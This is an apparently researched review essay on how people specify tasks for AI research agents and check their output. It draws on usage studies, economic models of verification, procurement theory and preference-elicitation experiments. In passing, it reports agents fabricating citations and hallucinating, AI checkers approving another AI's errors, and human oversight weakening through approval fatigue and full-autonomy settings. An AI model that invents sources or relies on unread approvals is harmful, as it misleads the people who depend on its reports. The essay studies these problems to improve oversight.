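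A different part of the study shows that people do ask an agent for more at once in their first request. For each of 5,000 people, the researchers took one opening message to Computer and one to Search, this time without matching the content. Messages to Computer covered 3.8 distinct occupational tasks on average, compared with 2.4 for Search. About half of the Computer messages needed real expertise in three or more fields, compared with 17% for Search.

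Users might respond to a capable agent by asking for more work without specifying it any better. For example, "Review the evidence on school start times, chart the effect sizes and draft a summary for the school board" contains three tasks and hardly any requirements, so it leaves more for the agent to guess than the student's original line did, and more to check in the results. The study classified what people asked for, so it can't show whether they also described the work in more detail.

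Perplexity studied its own products, and one of the paper's two corresponding authors works there. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* considers the matching sound but notes that it can't remove the authors' interest in the outcome. That interest matters most for the efficiency claims. The paper estimates that Computer cuts an average task from 269 minutes to 36, but 10 of those minutes are an assumed allowance for writing the prompt and reviewing the output. Nobody timed either activity, so the study can't show which takes longer.

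Medium or strong signs of dissatisfaction followed 1.3% of Computer's responses and 2.9% of Search's. The researchers inferred dissatisfaction from the user's next message, such as a correction or a repeated question, so this measure also misses errors that users overlook. A wrong citation, for example, is easier to overlook in a long result.

### Short commands and long runs

*Functional Flexibility in Generative AI Interfaces* (Lehmann and Buschek, 2024) describes a gap, found before chatbots became common, between the requests people imagine and the ones they type. In a survey, 121 people wrote down how they would delegate tasks to an AI in a text editor. Lehmann and Buschek describe many of these instructions as elaborate, although they averaged about six words for each stage of writing, which is brief by today's standards. When ten other people used a working prototype, they mostly typed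 bare commands because writing out the same kind of instruction repeatedly was tedious.

Lehmann and Buschek then put the common commands on a toolbar. The twelve people who tested this version used the buttons for routine jobs and put more effort into longer prompts for unusual ones. Repetition had shortened the prompts, and people were willing to write more once it was removed. This also explains why Lin found prompts growing longer within a session. Summarising one paragraph after another means repeating the same instruction, but a person working on one picture keeps adding to its description.

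The gap between the survey and the prototype is a reason for caution about the long AI briefs that Petridis and colleagues collected, since no system ever ran them. People writing an instruction at a researcher's request have nothing else to do at that moment, so they may write more than they would for a real agent. But the professionals might write just as much either way, because a brief for a long project isn't a repeated command.

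Programmers have delegated longer tasks than most users, and their records give some idea of how habits change. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* cites an analysis by McCain and colleagues of millions of interactions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from 25 to 45 minutes of unattended work. Experienced users gave the agent full autonomy in more than 40% of their sessions. The same paper cites Sarkar's study of tens of thousands of users of the coding tool Cursor, in which experienced developers moved from typing code to planning and supervising the agent.

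Sarkar's result is more relevant to the claim because planning includes deciding what to ask for, but supervising means that developers stayed involved after asking. McCain and colleagues' figures describe how long agents work and how much freedom users allow them. A user can grant full autonomy with a three-page specification or with one sentence, and a longer run may only mean that the model can now work for longer. To detect a move towards fuller requests, a company would have to track the length of first messages and the number of later corrections for comparable tasks.

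### Why a fee is not the same as reading time

The image studies concern costs that users can't avoid. Each new picture from a paid service costs money or uses up part of an allowance, so users' main options are to take more care over each attempt or to make fewer attempts. With a long report, users can also read less of it.

A user also knows about a fee or a limit before she writes the prompt, but she finds out how much reading the report requires only after it arrives, when it is too late to write a better request for that run. Science Says recommends showing people how much of their allowance they have used, on the grounds that awareness of the cost makes them prompt more deliberately. No comparable display shows the student that her half-minute request will lead to three hours of checking. She may learn this from experience, but that will affect her later requests more than her first.

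For professional work, reading the result probably costs more than running the agent. Perplexity's researchers put the cost of running the models at $4 to $10 per Computer task and use a wage of $46 an hour for business work. At that wage, the 109-minute review from GDPval costs about $84, at least eight times as much as the run. A user who weighed the two costs dollar for dollar would respond far more strongly to the reading time than to the fee. Users may not weigh them this way, because only the fee appears on a bill.

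A fee also doesn't make the result harder to judge. Midjourney users who began paying could still see at once that a shirt was the wrong colour, so they learned from each attempt what to change. A long report takes longer to check, and some errors stay hidden even after an hour. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work* (2025), people who handed whole tasks to AI worked 17.7% slower, largely because of the time they spent verifying and debugging. Users delegating such work have a stronger reason than Midjourney users to get the request right the first time, but they learn less from each draft about what to ask for.

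A direct test would keep the price constant and vary how much users have to read. An agent could do the same research for everyone but return two pages to some users and thirty to others, chosen at random. Researchers could then compare how much each group wrote in its next opening request, how many corrections followed and how long people kept the report open. They would need the last measure because they couldn't tell from prompts alone whether a user who made no corrections had accepted thirty pages unread or had written a request so good that nothing needed fixing.

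## Does checking the results shrink or become the main human task?

If an agent can write a report for a few dollars, the scarce human contribution may be checking whether the report is right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make this argument for the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). They expect people's limited capacity to verify results, rather than a shortage of intelligence, to hold back growth. If they are right, users who write better requests would still have to check the results, which is the hardest part of their work.

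### Why verification could stay expensive

Catalini and colleagues compare two costs for every task. Put into words, the first is

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

Computing power and available knowledge both grow, so this cost keeps falling. The second is

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience

Checking a result can take milliseconds, as when a compiler reports an error, or years, as when an investor waits to see whether a start-up succeeds. The checker is responsible for any undetected error throughout that time, so the model includes the whole wait in the burden of checking, even if the checking itself takes an hour. Experience reduces this burden because an expert can often foresee the outcome. The student can find out in minutes whether a cited trial exists. She might have to wait years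 to learn whether later start times would raise grades in her own district, and only someone who knows the field well could judge that sooner.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, agents take over a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. People verify the result if doing so costs less than the most they are willing to pay for safety. More computing power lets agents take over more tasks but doesn't make any of them quicker to check. This enlarges the "Runaway Risk Zone", the set of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

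Delegating to agents also erodes the experience that keeps the cost of checking down. People gain experience by doing routine work and lose it over time. If agents do half of that work and no training replaces it, the long-run stock of experience in the model halves and, at the same wage, the cost of verification doubles. A doctoral student, for example, learns to recognise a weak trial partly by reading many trials, and she now delegates that reading.

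Checking could become the most valuable thing people do and still take up little of their day. When verification costs more than the budget for it, a user does better to skip it, particularly if someone else suffers from the errors. Catalini and colleagues expect a lot of output to go unverified for this reason. They expect companies to pay for expert checkers where mistakes are expensive for the company itself, as in healthcare or finance, and even there to check only samples.

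The argument is purely theoretical, and it depends heavily on how the model defines verification. The model assumes that verifying a task takes the same effort however often the agent makes mistakes, so a more reliable agent is no easier to check. Once software can carry out a check, such as testing whether a program runs correctly, the model counts that check as execution, so human verification covers only what machines can't yet measure. This makes human verification scarce almost by definition, but leaves open how much of it there will be.

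Catalini and colleagues also doubt that AI can safely check AI, because a checker that shares the agent's blind spots will approve its mistakes. The danger is real, but they assume the size of the effect instead of measuring it.

### How much checking is worth the effort

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* takes the error rate into account. A worker in this model makes two choices: the share of tasks she delegates, d, and the effort she puts into checking each delegated result, s. She succeeds at a task with probability p_w if she does it by hand, and the AI succeeds with probability p_a. If the AI makes an error, she catches it with probability φ(s), then redoes the task herself. Her overall success rate is

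success = (1 − d) × p_w + d × [p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w]

Her cost has the same structure. C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI and C_v(s) the cost of checking:

cost = (1 − d) × C_w + d × [C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w]

The user weighs the benefit of success against the loss from failure and this cost. She catches the obvious errors in the first few minutes of checking, and fewer with each further minute. The paper's main example uses φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is her skill at catching errors.

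The jumps come from d, the share of her tasks that she delegates. For any given amount of checking, delegating 60% of her tasks brings exactly 60% of the gain or loss from delegating all of them. She should therefore delegate everything if delegation is even slightly better than working by hand, and nothing if it is slightly worse. A tiny change in her skill or the AI's can move her from one extreme to the other.

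Suppose, following the paper's example, that success adds 8 to her payoff, failure subtracts 6, running the AI subtracts nothing and each unit of checking subtracts 1. Working by hand subtracts 1.35 and succeeds 75% of the time, for a net payoff of 3.15. The AI succeeds 65% of the time, so delegating without checking gives her 3.10, and she keeps working by hand. If the AI's success rate rises to 66%, delegating without checking gives her 3.24, so she delegates everything. She doesn't check the results, because with α at 0.1 she would catch too few errors to make it worthwhile. The improvement in the AI therefore lowers the share of correct results from 75% to 66%.

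| AI's success rate | Skill at catching errors (α) | Her best choice | Errors caught | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.10 | Work by hand | – | 75% |
| 66% | 0.10 | Delegate without checking | 0% | 66% |
| 65% | 0.20 | Work by hand | – | 75% |
| 65% | 0.21 | Delegate and check | 14% | 69% |
| 65% | 0.50 | Delegate and check | 44% | 77% |
| 65% | 1.00 | Delegate and check | 60% | 81% |

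Becoming a slightly better checker can also make her results worse. When α rises from 0.20 to 0.21, she switches from working by hand to delegating everything and checking it, but she catches only one error in seven. Her results are better than by hand only once α exceeds about 0.41. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual, because the best amount of checking rises from zero. The jumps in delegation are also less abrupt if each additional share of work is harder to hand over than the last, since she may then delegate only part of the work.

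She isn't being careless in any of these cases. Unchecked delegation saves her all the effort of the work, while most of the harm from errors falls on her employer. In the example, the employer has almost twice as much at stake in each result as she does. When she starts delegating to the 66% AI, her net benefit rises slightly, but the employer's falls from 7.1 to 5.2. The student is in a similar position if her supervisor or later readers will rely on the review.

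In this model, checking shrinks as AI improves. For a worker with α at 1, the best checking effort falls from 0.77 when the AI succeeds 65% of the time to 0.46 at 80% and 0.18 at 90%. She stops checking at about 94.5%, when roughly one result in eighteen is still wrong. If both success and failure mattered ten times as much to her, she would keep checking until the AI succeeded about 99.5% of the time. Better agents therefore make less checking worthwhile on a given task, but people may respond by giving them higher-stakes tasks.

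These figures apply when she knows how often the AI succeeds. If she overestimates its success rate, she checks even less. The model also leaves out false alarms, so she never wastes time redoing a correct result.

As an illustration, the paper fits its model to data from one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician's findings matched the experts' on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases without AI and in 15 with it, while the AI alone matched them in 14. Each case took about a third less time with AI. Under the paper's model, these numbers imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference could easily be chance, but the example shows how review can take up most of the remaining time and still correct very little.

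### Review that is needed, done and effective

How much review a result needs depends on the stakes and on how likely it is to be wrong. How much review people do can be measured by their time and behaviour, and how well it works by the share of errors they find. Readers can easily mistake a measure of one of these for a measure of another. For example, a survey in which people say they spend more effort on checking doesn't show that they catch more errors.

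*Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that effort moved from producing ideas to verifying them. In mid-2025, 54 researchers, most of them doctoral students, used an AI system that turns a few keywords into a research proposal. They were randomly assigned, 18 to each, to three versions that gave them different amounts of control. In the version with the least control, agents did everything after the researcher settled on an initial idea. Researchers using the version with the most control could also choose papers, edit the text and respond to the AI's critiques. Participants worked for 35 to 40 minutes, then filled in a survey and gave an interview.

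In the interviews, people described checking citations, judging methods and working out whether a plan was feasible without having taken part in the reasoning behind it. One said, "I gave the AI keywords, and it gave me a whole page to read."

That is good evidence of what the work felt like, but nobody timed the work. Average workload scores were between 50 and 53 in all three groups, with no significant difference, but the groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only large differences. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much effort moved or whether total effort rose or fell.

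In the logs, people with the least control requested a full proposal about 12 times an hour, compared with about six in the other groups. They had no other way to revise a draft. Some therefore wrote more detailed prompts, but like the Midjourney users, they still made more than one request.

Several participants needed to check the AI's output but couldn't. The AI suggested social network analysis to one doctoral student, who could not tell whether the method suited the research question. Another said the system "made it easier to just accept what it generated as truth" because it cited papers and sounded reasonable. More time would have helped the second student more than the first, who lacked the knowledge to judge the method.

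### What people do when the stakes rise

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied review on a much larger scale, using 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. To protect privacy, a language model read and classified the conversations, and the researchers saw only grouped results. The model sorted tasks into four levels of stakes, from private and easily reversible work to decisions with severe financial, legal or public consequences.

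| | Lowest stakes | Highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 6.5 | 12.4 |
| Users mainly take the output unmodified | 21% | 13% |
| Users mainly rework it for their own purposes | 46% | 52% |

People therefore do more with the output when more depends on it, as both economic models would predict, but they don't keep becoming more critical. Reworking peaks at 60% at the second-highest level of stakes, then declines. Critical requests for specific changes are most common when stakes are moderate. At the highest level, the share of conversations in which users mainly ask for explanations or more detail rises from 11% to 21%.

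Shao and colleagues present that jump as users scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they warn that it might mean weaker oversight where oversight matters most. Both readings are possible. A person who asks an AI to explain a contract clause may be testing the advice or simply trying to follow it, and the explanation comes from the same system that might have made a mistake in the advice.

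The study also can't show which reviews were effective. A user may copy an answer unchanged after checking it carefully and finding nothing wrong, or rewrite it and still keep a false claim. The classifications are uncertain too. For each feature, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations and revised the model's instructions until the labels matched. That match is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on the other conversations.

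The data exclude Anthropic's agent products, so people in these conversations usually see each answer soon after asking. An agent that works alone for an hour gives them fewer chances to object. Even in the chat product, users left more of the work to the AI when they wanted a finished document. Shao and colleagues classified 59% of conversations about creating presentations as ones in which the AI worked with little or no human input, compared with 18% of conversations overall. A research report is also a finished document, but its mistakes are harder to spot than a badly laid-out slide.

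### Approving is not the same as checking

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. People can approve these requests without reading them, so an approval doesn't always mean that someone reviewed the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when users face one request after another and stop paying attention to what they are allowing. The paper also argues that people often can't keep up with an agent in real time.

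Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest why some users don't supervise agents closely. One said they often approved the agent's requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". Another thought that following an agent too closely would defeat the purpose and make them "more of a maintainer of AI". Others turn off approval requests and give the agent full autonomy, as experienced users of Claude Code often do.

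Counts of approvals and interruptions are a poor measure of how well people oversee agents. A user who interrupts may have caught a mistake or changed her mind, and one who grants full autonomy may still read the finished work line by line.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work to test whether review works. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with the agent, which sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed and sometimes code with a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt.

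Participants readily noticed the faulty code when it failed visibly, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident in their reviews. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the problem, and some saw the evidence and misread it.

A fabricated citation in a literature review resembles a silent defect, because the report reads just as smoothly with it. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people, one of whom said that discovering a made-up article "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify more. Others said they checked less once the AI had done well for a while. As agents improve and users come across fewer errors, they get fewer reminders to check and less practice at finding the errors that remain.

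### Can a better specification replace review?

Specification and review are substitutes if doing more of one makes the other less worthwhile, and complements if it makes the other more worthwhile. Which they are depends on the kind of error.

The delegation model has no variable for the quality of a request, but a fuller request could raise the AI's success rate, leaving fewer errors to find. It could also raise α, because a user who has written down her criteria knows what to look for. For the worker in the table with α at 0.5, the best checking effort is 0.79. If a better request raises the AI's success rate from 65% to 75%, that effort falls to 0.51, so specification partly replaces review. If the request instead doubles α, her effort barely changes, but she catches 60% of errors instead of 44%. A worker who wasn't checking because α was too low might now find it worthwhile.

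The student's written requirements make some errors less likely and easier to spot. If she has asked for studies of 13- to 18-year-olds that used wrist monitors, the agent is less likely to include a study of 11-year-olds, and she can quickly see whether it did. But an invented trial of 15-year-olds wearing wrist monitors would meet both requirements, and so would a real trial whose results the agent had misread. She can tell the agent not to invent sources, but she still has to open them to check that it didn't.

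The conversation data allow a rough estimate of how much trouble a better request could prevent. About half of the conversations involved friction, defined as anything that slowed the user down. An underspecified request caused 19% of these cases, and in another 42% an underspecified request and the model's misinterpretation of it made each other worse. The other 39% came from the model alone, mostly because it lacked some ability, and hallucination made up 8% of the total. A fuller request might therefore have helped in up to about three-fifths of the cases. But these figures include only trouble that surfaced in the conversation. Because a false claim may never surface, the true share of errors that a fuller request can't prevent is probably higher.

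Checking facts also takes time even when there are no errors. If the student spends two minutes on each of her 120 references, she needs four hours, whether two of them are wrong or twenty. Explaining her question better won't reduce that time. Asking for only the 30 most important studies would cut it to one hour, but she would then depend on the agent's judgement of which studies matter.

Catalini and colleagues argue that review can make a full specification unnecessary. They point out that people can safely use AI to predict how proteins fold or to find mathematical proofs without specifying the method, because they can verify the answer. This argument is strong where a reliable test exists. But even a proof needs an exact statement of what it must prove. A literature review has no comparable test, and the student can notice that an important outcome is missing only if she knows she wanted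 it, even if she never wrote it down.

People who care about a result tend to put more effort into both specifying the task and checking the work. In the conversation data, requests for the highest-stakes tasks were 21% more specific than those for the lowest, and the conversations had almost twice as many turns. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues wrote long prompts when thinking about the task and short ones when "mindless". In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, oversight included setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it and reviewing its work afterwards. Expertise helps with both specifying and checking. In the study of research proposals, a doctoral student who knew the expected length of a biological material could ask for it in the prompt and recognise that the answer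 was in the right range.

Higher stakes and greater expertise could explain why users who specify more also review more, so these findings don't show that specifying more causes more reviewing. They are still evidence against a simple trade-off in which users write longer requests and then read less.

A detailed specification could still make users less careful. Some of the 17 developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although a test covers only what its author thought to include. Similarly, once the student has ticked off all ten requirements on her list, the review looks finished, and she may never open the sources.

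## Can users say in advance what they want from research?

The example with ten requirements assumed that the student could list most of them before reading any trials. But she may have preferences she can't put into words, or she may not have formed them yet because they depend on what the literature contains. Spending longer on the request helps with the first problem but does little for the second.

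### What professionals put in a brief

The paired briefs for a colleague and an AI come from a January 2026 study by Petridis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who recruited participants from their own institution. Each participant imagined managing a team and described a project that would occupy a new member for a few months. Three of the projects were literature reviews. The researchers gave participants 20 minutes for each brief and told them that the AI could search the web, run code and write documents. Some participants wrote the brief for the colleague first and others started with the one for the AI, so that practice wouldn't favour either.

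The AI briefs averaged 346 words and the human ones 175. Much of the difference came from three kinds of instruction. All 16 participants told the AI in detail what to produce. One, for example, wanted a score from 0 to 100, with reasons, for how novel a piece of research was. Eight named the sources it should use. At least seven set conditions under which it had to stop and report. One researcher, in her brief for a literature review, told the AI to get her approval for its search criteria before it started searching.

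Participants included much of this detail because they doubted that an AI could infer what they meant. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was miserable to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Participants also deliberately left details out of their instructions to colleagues. The participant planning a home renovation listed city departments for the AI to consult, but said he wouldn't hire a person who didn't already know to consult them.

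A person can decide on outputs and sources before the work starts, while a stopping point lets her put off a decision until she has something to look at. The researcher with the literature review first wrote a plain list of tasks, felt intimidated by its "finality", and then added points at which the AI had to consult her. The long AI briefs therefore contained plans to consult the participants later as well as fuller specifications, and their length overstates how much the participants could decide in advance.

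In interviews afterwards, participants said their briefs felt complete. But one said that people often "don't necessarily have a clear picture" of what they want at the start, and another wanted an AI that would guide users through writing the specification. No agent ran the tasks, so participants never saw results that could have exposed a missing requirement, and the study can't show whether the extra 171 words would have improved anything. The participants were also technical staff at a large company, where they didn't see most of the cost of computing, and people who pay for each run might write differently.

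### Choosing without being able to explain the choice

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured how well people describe preferences they already have. They asked 267 US adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still in view, each person wrote instructions for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries for them. The AI's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. Each person then chose from 13 new pairs, and the researchers tested how many of these choices Claude Opus 4.5 could predict from different kinds of information.

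| Information given to the AI | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

The written instructions produced about two-thirds as much improvement as the choices did. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if the choices were difficult or revealing, but not if they were easy ones where almost everyone picks the same lottery.

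People's instructions averaged 239 characters, or about 40 words, compared with 1,546 characters for the AI-written ones. People used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as the AI did, while the AI used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did. People had the same choices on the screen as the AI, but they had trouble turning that information into a description that would apply to new cases.

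Having an AI write users' prompts didn't always help. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it predicted 71% of choices from instructions it had written itself, no better than from people's own. It predicted 74% from instructions Claude had written. The quality of the instructions therefore mattered more than whether a person or an AI had written them.

Instructions worked least well for people whose preferences were hard to summarise. Many people, for example, prefer the safer of two lotteries but switch to the riskier one when the chances of winning in both shrink by the same proportion, which contradicts standard economic theory. The experiment could detect up to four such departures per person. Each one lowered the AI's success by 4.1 percentage points when it worked from instructions and by 2.6 when it worked from choices.

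Participants also couldn't tell which method suited them. Instructions worked better for 28% of them and choices for 46%, with the rest tied. Of the participants who did better with one method, 56% picked the better one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

The overall gap of three points is small. It could be wider for literature reviews, which involve many more considerations than choosing a lottery, but nobody in this experiment delegated research. The result does suggest that the student could give the agent five studies she would include and five she would leave out, instead of defining a "rigorous" study. She would still have to check that her examples agreed with her instructions. When examples and instructions favored different lotteries in the experiment, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

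Examples help the student convey a preference she already has. Someone comparing two lotteries can see every prize and probability before choosing, but the student doesn't yet know what studies exist.

### Preferences that appear after a proposal

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, compared single requests with conversations. An AI agent had to assign each of ten San Francisco schools one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. A language model played 436 simulated users (principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators), each with a hidden scoring rule. The rule covered the start time at one school, the number of pupils starting at the same time (which determines how many buses the district needs) and the average change from the current timetable. Half the simulated users spoke vaguely, as in "mornings are hard for families",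 and half gave figures.

The researchers counted a success when the agent found a schedule with the highest score that the user's rule allowed.

| | Vague users | Precise users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 15.6% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| One message, told to share everything | 19.3% | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Conversation | 56.9% | 73.4% | 65.1% |

Telling users to share everything at the start closed only about a fifth of the gap between a single message and a conversation. Drossman and colleagues conclude that the rest of the gap exists because users discover their preferences along the way, not because they hold information back. In their example, a user asks for a later start, sees a schedule in which too many pupils arrive at once, and only then mentions crowding.

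That conclusion is too strong to draw from simulated users. Each one had its scoring rule in its instructions from the beginning, so it had no preferences to discover. It also had to keep to its manner of speaking, so a vague user avoided numbers even when told to share everything. A real person who wanted to write a full specification wouldn't be restricted in this way.

The conversations had other advantages. They averaged 6.5 turns, and the researchers scored each one by the best schedule proposed in any turn, while a single message produced only one schedule. During a conversation, simulated users could also check whether a proposal reached the maximum score, and half of them learned which of their wishes it had missed. Some of the 39-point advantage over the fullest single message must come from the extra attempts and feedback. The experiment is better evidence that feedback improves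 results than that people can't state their wishes beforehand.

The real project behind the simulation offers better evidence on that point. San Francisco's school district let parents, principals and officials explore possible schedules with interactive tools, after a similar effort in Boston failed because people felt excluded. According to Drossman and colleagues, people often didn't know which trade-offs they would accept until they saw a concrete proposal.

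One reason is that users couldn't know what was possible. In one of the simulated conversations, a principal wanted the school to start at 9:30 with less disruption across the district. The agent found that no schedule with that start time kept the average change below 16 minutes. The principal then had to decide for the first time which wish mattered more.

Research requests have the same problem. Suppose the student asks for randomised trials that used wrist monitors on 13- to 18-year-olds, and only two exist. She could accept sleep diaries, younger children or weaker study designs, and her choice might depend on how many studies each concession would add. She could write a rule in advance, such as "if you find fewer than ten trials, accept sleep diaries", but she would have to guess which requirement will be too strict. With ten requirements, she would need many such rules, most of which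 would never apply.

### Why builders leave complex plans incomplete

Someone commissioning a building must also decide how much to settle before work starts. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, modelled this decision together with the choice of contract. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder agrees a sum in advance and keeps any savings, so the work tends to cost less, but the buyer and builder must negotiate a new price for every change to the plans. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and pays a fee. The builder then has less reason to economise, but changes are easy to agree.

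Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, give a simplified version. Leaving out the number of bidders, the buyer's expected payoff is

τ × v + (1 − τ) × v_change − c − d(τ, T)

Here τ is the completeness of the plans, the probability that they cover whatever comes up during the work. The building is worth v to the buyer if the plans suffice and v_change if they need changing. Construction costs c, and writing plans of completeness τ for a project of complexity T costs d. Fixed-price contracts have a lower c but also a lower v_change.

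The buyer should keep adding detail until the cost of making the plans slightly more complete equals the benefit, v minus v_change. In a more complex project, each increase in completeness costs more, so she stops sooner. She also stops sooner under a cost-plus contract, because gaps in the plans do less harm.

An invented example shows how the two choices interact. Let v be 100 and the cost of planning be T × τ² / 2. Under a fixed price, construction costs 30 and a building whose plans need changing is worth 40. Under cost-plus, construction costs 45 and such a building is worth 80.

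| Complexity (T) | Fixed price: best completeness | Fixed price: payoff | Cost-plus: best completeness | Cost-plus: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 50 | 50% | 40 |
| 64 | 94% | 38.1 | 31% | 38.1 |
| 100 | 60% | 28 | 20% | 37 |
| 200 | 30% | 19 | 10% | 36 |

For simple projects, the buyer does best with complete plans and a fixed price. Once complexity passes 64, she does best with a cost-plus contract and much less complete plans.

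Bajari and colleagues compared the theory with about 4,100 private building projects in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Buyers negotiated with a builder for nearly half of them and used open bidding for 18%. They were more likely to negotiate when projects were larger and more complicated. The data don't include the type of contract or how complete the plans were, so the researchers relied on industry sources for the link between negotiation and cost-plus contracts. The evidence therefore supports the model's prediction about flexibility more directly than its prediction about unfinished plans.

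A fixed-price contract resembles one full request whose result the user accepts as delivered, while a cost-plus contract resembles a short request followed by several rounds of changes. If the analogy holds, the model predicts that users should specify less at the start and revise more for the most open-ended research, which is the opposite of the claim.

The two predictions differ because the ten-requirement example changed only the length of a review, while stating a requirement always took three minutes. In the procurement model, the requirements themselves become harder to state. A report can be long without being open-ended. If the student wants a table of sample sizes and effects from 120 trials, she can name every column beforehand, so a full request makes sense even though the result will be long. If she asks why later start times seem to have helped some districts and not others,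 the answer might fit on three pages, but she can't list the explanations worth pursuing until she has seen some of the evidence.

### Where the comparison with builders fails

In the procurement model, changes are expensive partly because the two sides bargain over them. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* describes a builder who spots a flaw in the plans, bids low to win the job and expects to profit when the buyer has to pay for the correction. For highway paving, *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* estimates that adapting unfinished plans costs about ten percent of the winning bid. A research agent doesn't demand more money when the student changes her mind, which favours even shorter first requests than the model suggests.

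The student has to read the revised report, and revisions can damage parts that were right. In the numerical example, suppose these drawbacks lower the value of a project with changes from 80 to 65 under the flexible arrangement. The single full request is then still the better choice up to a complexity of about 119 instead of 64. Users who prefer the flexible arrangement should also specify more than before. The burden of review therefore gives users a reason to specify more, in line with the claim, but it doesn't make complex work easier to specify. At a complexity of 119, even the best single request covers only about half of what might come up.

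An agent can also produce a trial version with little effort, which a builder rarely can. Petridis and colleagues propose that an agent write an outline or one finished paragraph before the full report, or carry out the whole task on a handful of papers. A trial run might show that the agent can't open an important database, or that it writes an outline without first grouping the papers by theme. The user could then recognise a problem instead of foreseeing it. The researchers didn't build or test such a system, and a trial on a few papers may miss conflicts that appear among a hundred. But if trial versions work, the student could find some of her missing requirements without reading thirty pages.

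Buyers can also do the work themselves. In an earlier version of their paper, Bajari and Tadelis (2000) concluded that the more complex a product is, the stronger the case for making it in-house. For the student, that would mean reading the central studies herself and delegating the searching and tabulating.

### What the first request can contain

Scope, sources and format are the easiest requirements to state early. The student can choose the age range, countries, publication years, databases, length and citation style without seeing a draft. She may still forget to state them, and scope was among the details that the researchers studied by Wen and colleagues most often left out at first. Even a clear scope such as "teenagers only" has borderline cases. She may not think about whether to include a study that follows pupils from age 11 to 15 until the agent finds one.

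Standards of quality are harder to put into words, but the user can often convey them with examples. She can also explain what the review is for, which helps the agent make choices she hasn't foreseen.

Users are most likely to discover requirements from drafts when those requirements depend on the findings. For example, they may need to decide which requirement to relax when too few studies meet all of them, which themes deserve the most space, and how to treat trials that disagree. Sometimes a draft shows users that they asked the wrong question. If sleep improved in nearly every trial but grades rarely did, the student may decide that her thesis should be about grades.

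Some users get good results from one careful request. In the blog post *Working with AI agents changes what the work is*, an academic describes spending an hour or more, sometimes over several days, preparing a significant task. The preparation includes a statement of the goal, reference documents, examples of good output and a list of constraints. When it goes well, the agent produces something useful on the first or second pass. Without this preparation, the output is generic and later rounds are frustrating.

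This is one person's experience, with no measured comparison, and the tasks include formatting slides and checking notes as well as intellectual work. The author also credits years of writing down frameworks and descriptions of good work, and so had worked out much of what they wanted before making the request. A doctoral student starting her first review has no such record, so she would have to guess requirements that an experienced researcher could copy from an old brief. After reading one draft closely, she could write a fuller request for her next review.

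## How much does a fuller request improve a research report?

Researchers can measure how much a fuller request improves a report by giving an agent the same question with and without some of its details, then comparing the reports. Wen and colleagues did this with a test called UNDERSPEC-DR. They chose which details to remove based on what real users had left out.

### What three researchers left out

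The three junior researchers in the study worked in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science. For two weeks they asked DR Tulu, an open research agent, questions from their own work. If an answer didn't satisfy them, they rewrote the question and asked again until one did. The agent couldn't hold a conversation, so each new version had to make sense on its own.

Wen and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 203 questions. In 176 cases, the last version added information. Two team members separately labelled the additions, then agreed on three categories that cover 94% of these cases. Scope was missing from 45% of the first versions, precise terminology from 37% and preferences about the answer from 33%. About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

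The researchers shared only the questions that the agent had failed to answer well the first time, so the 203 pairs can't show how often a short question is good enough. They also don't show how many of the additions could have been in the first question. For example, someone who learns the name of a technique from the first report couldn't have included it when they first asked.

### Taking details out of complete questions

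For the main experiment, Wen and colleagues took nearly 900 questions from three benchmarks (standard test sets) that call for long answers. A language model rewrote each question in up to four ways. It removed the scope, replaced technical terms with generic words, dropped the user's preferences, or did all three. For example, "post-tonsillectomy bleeding" became "bleeding" in one question, and the species name *Duddingtonia flagrans* became "a fungus" in another.

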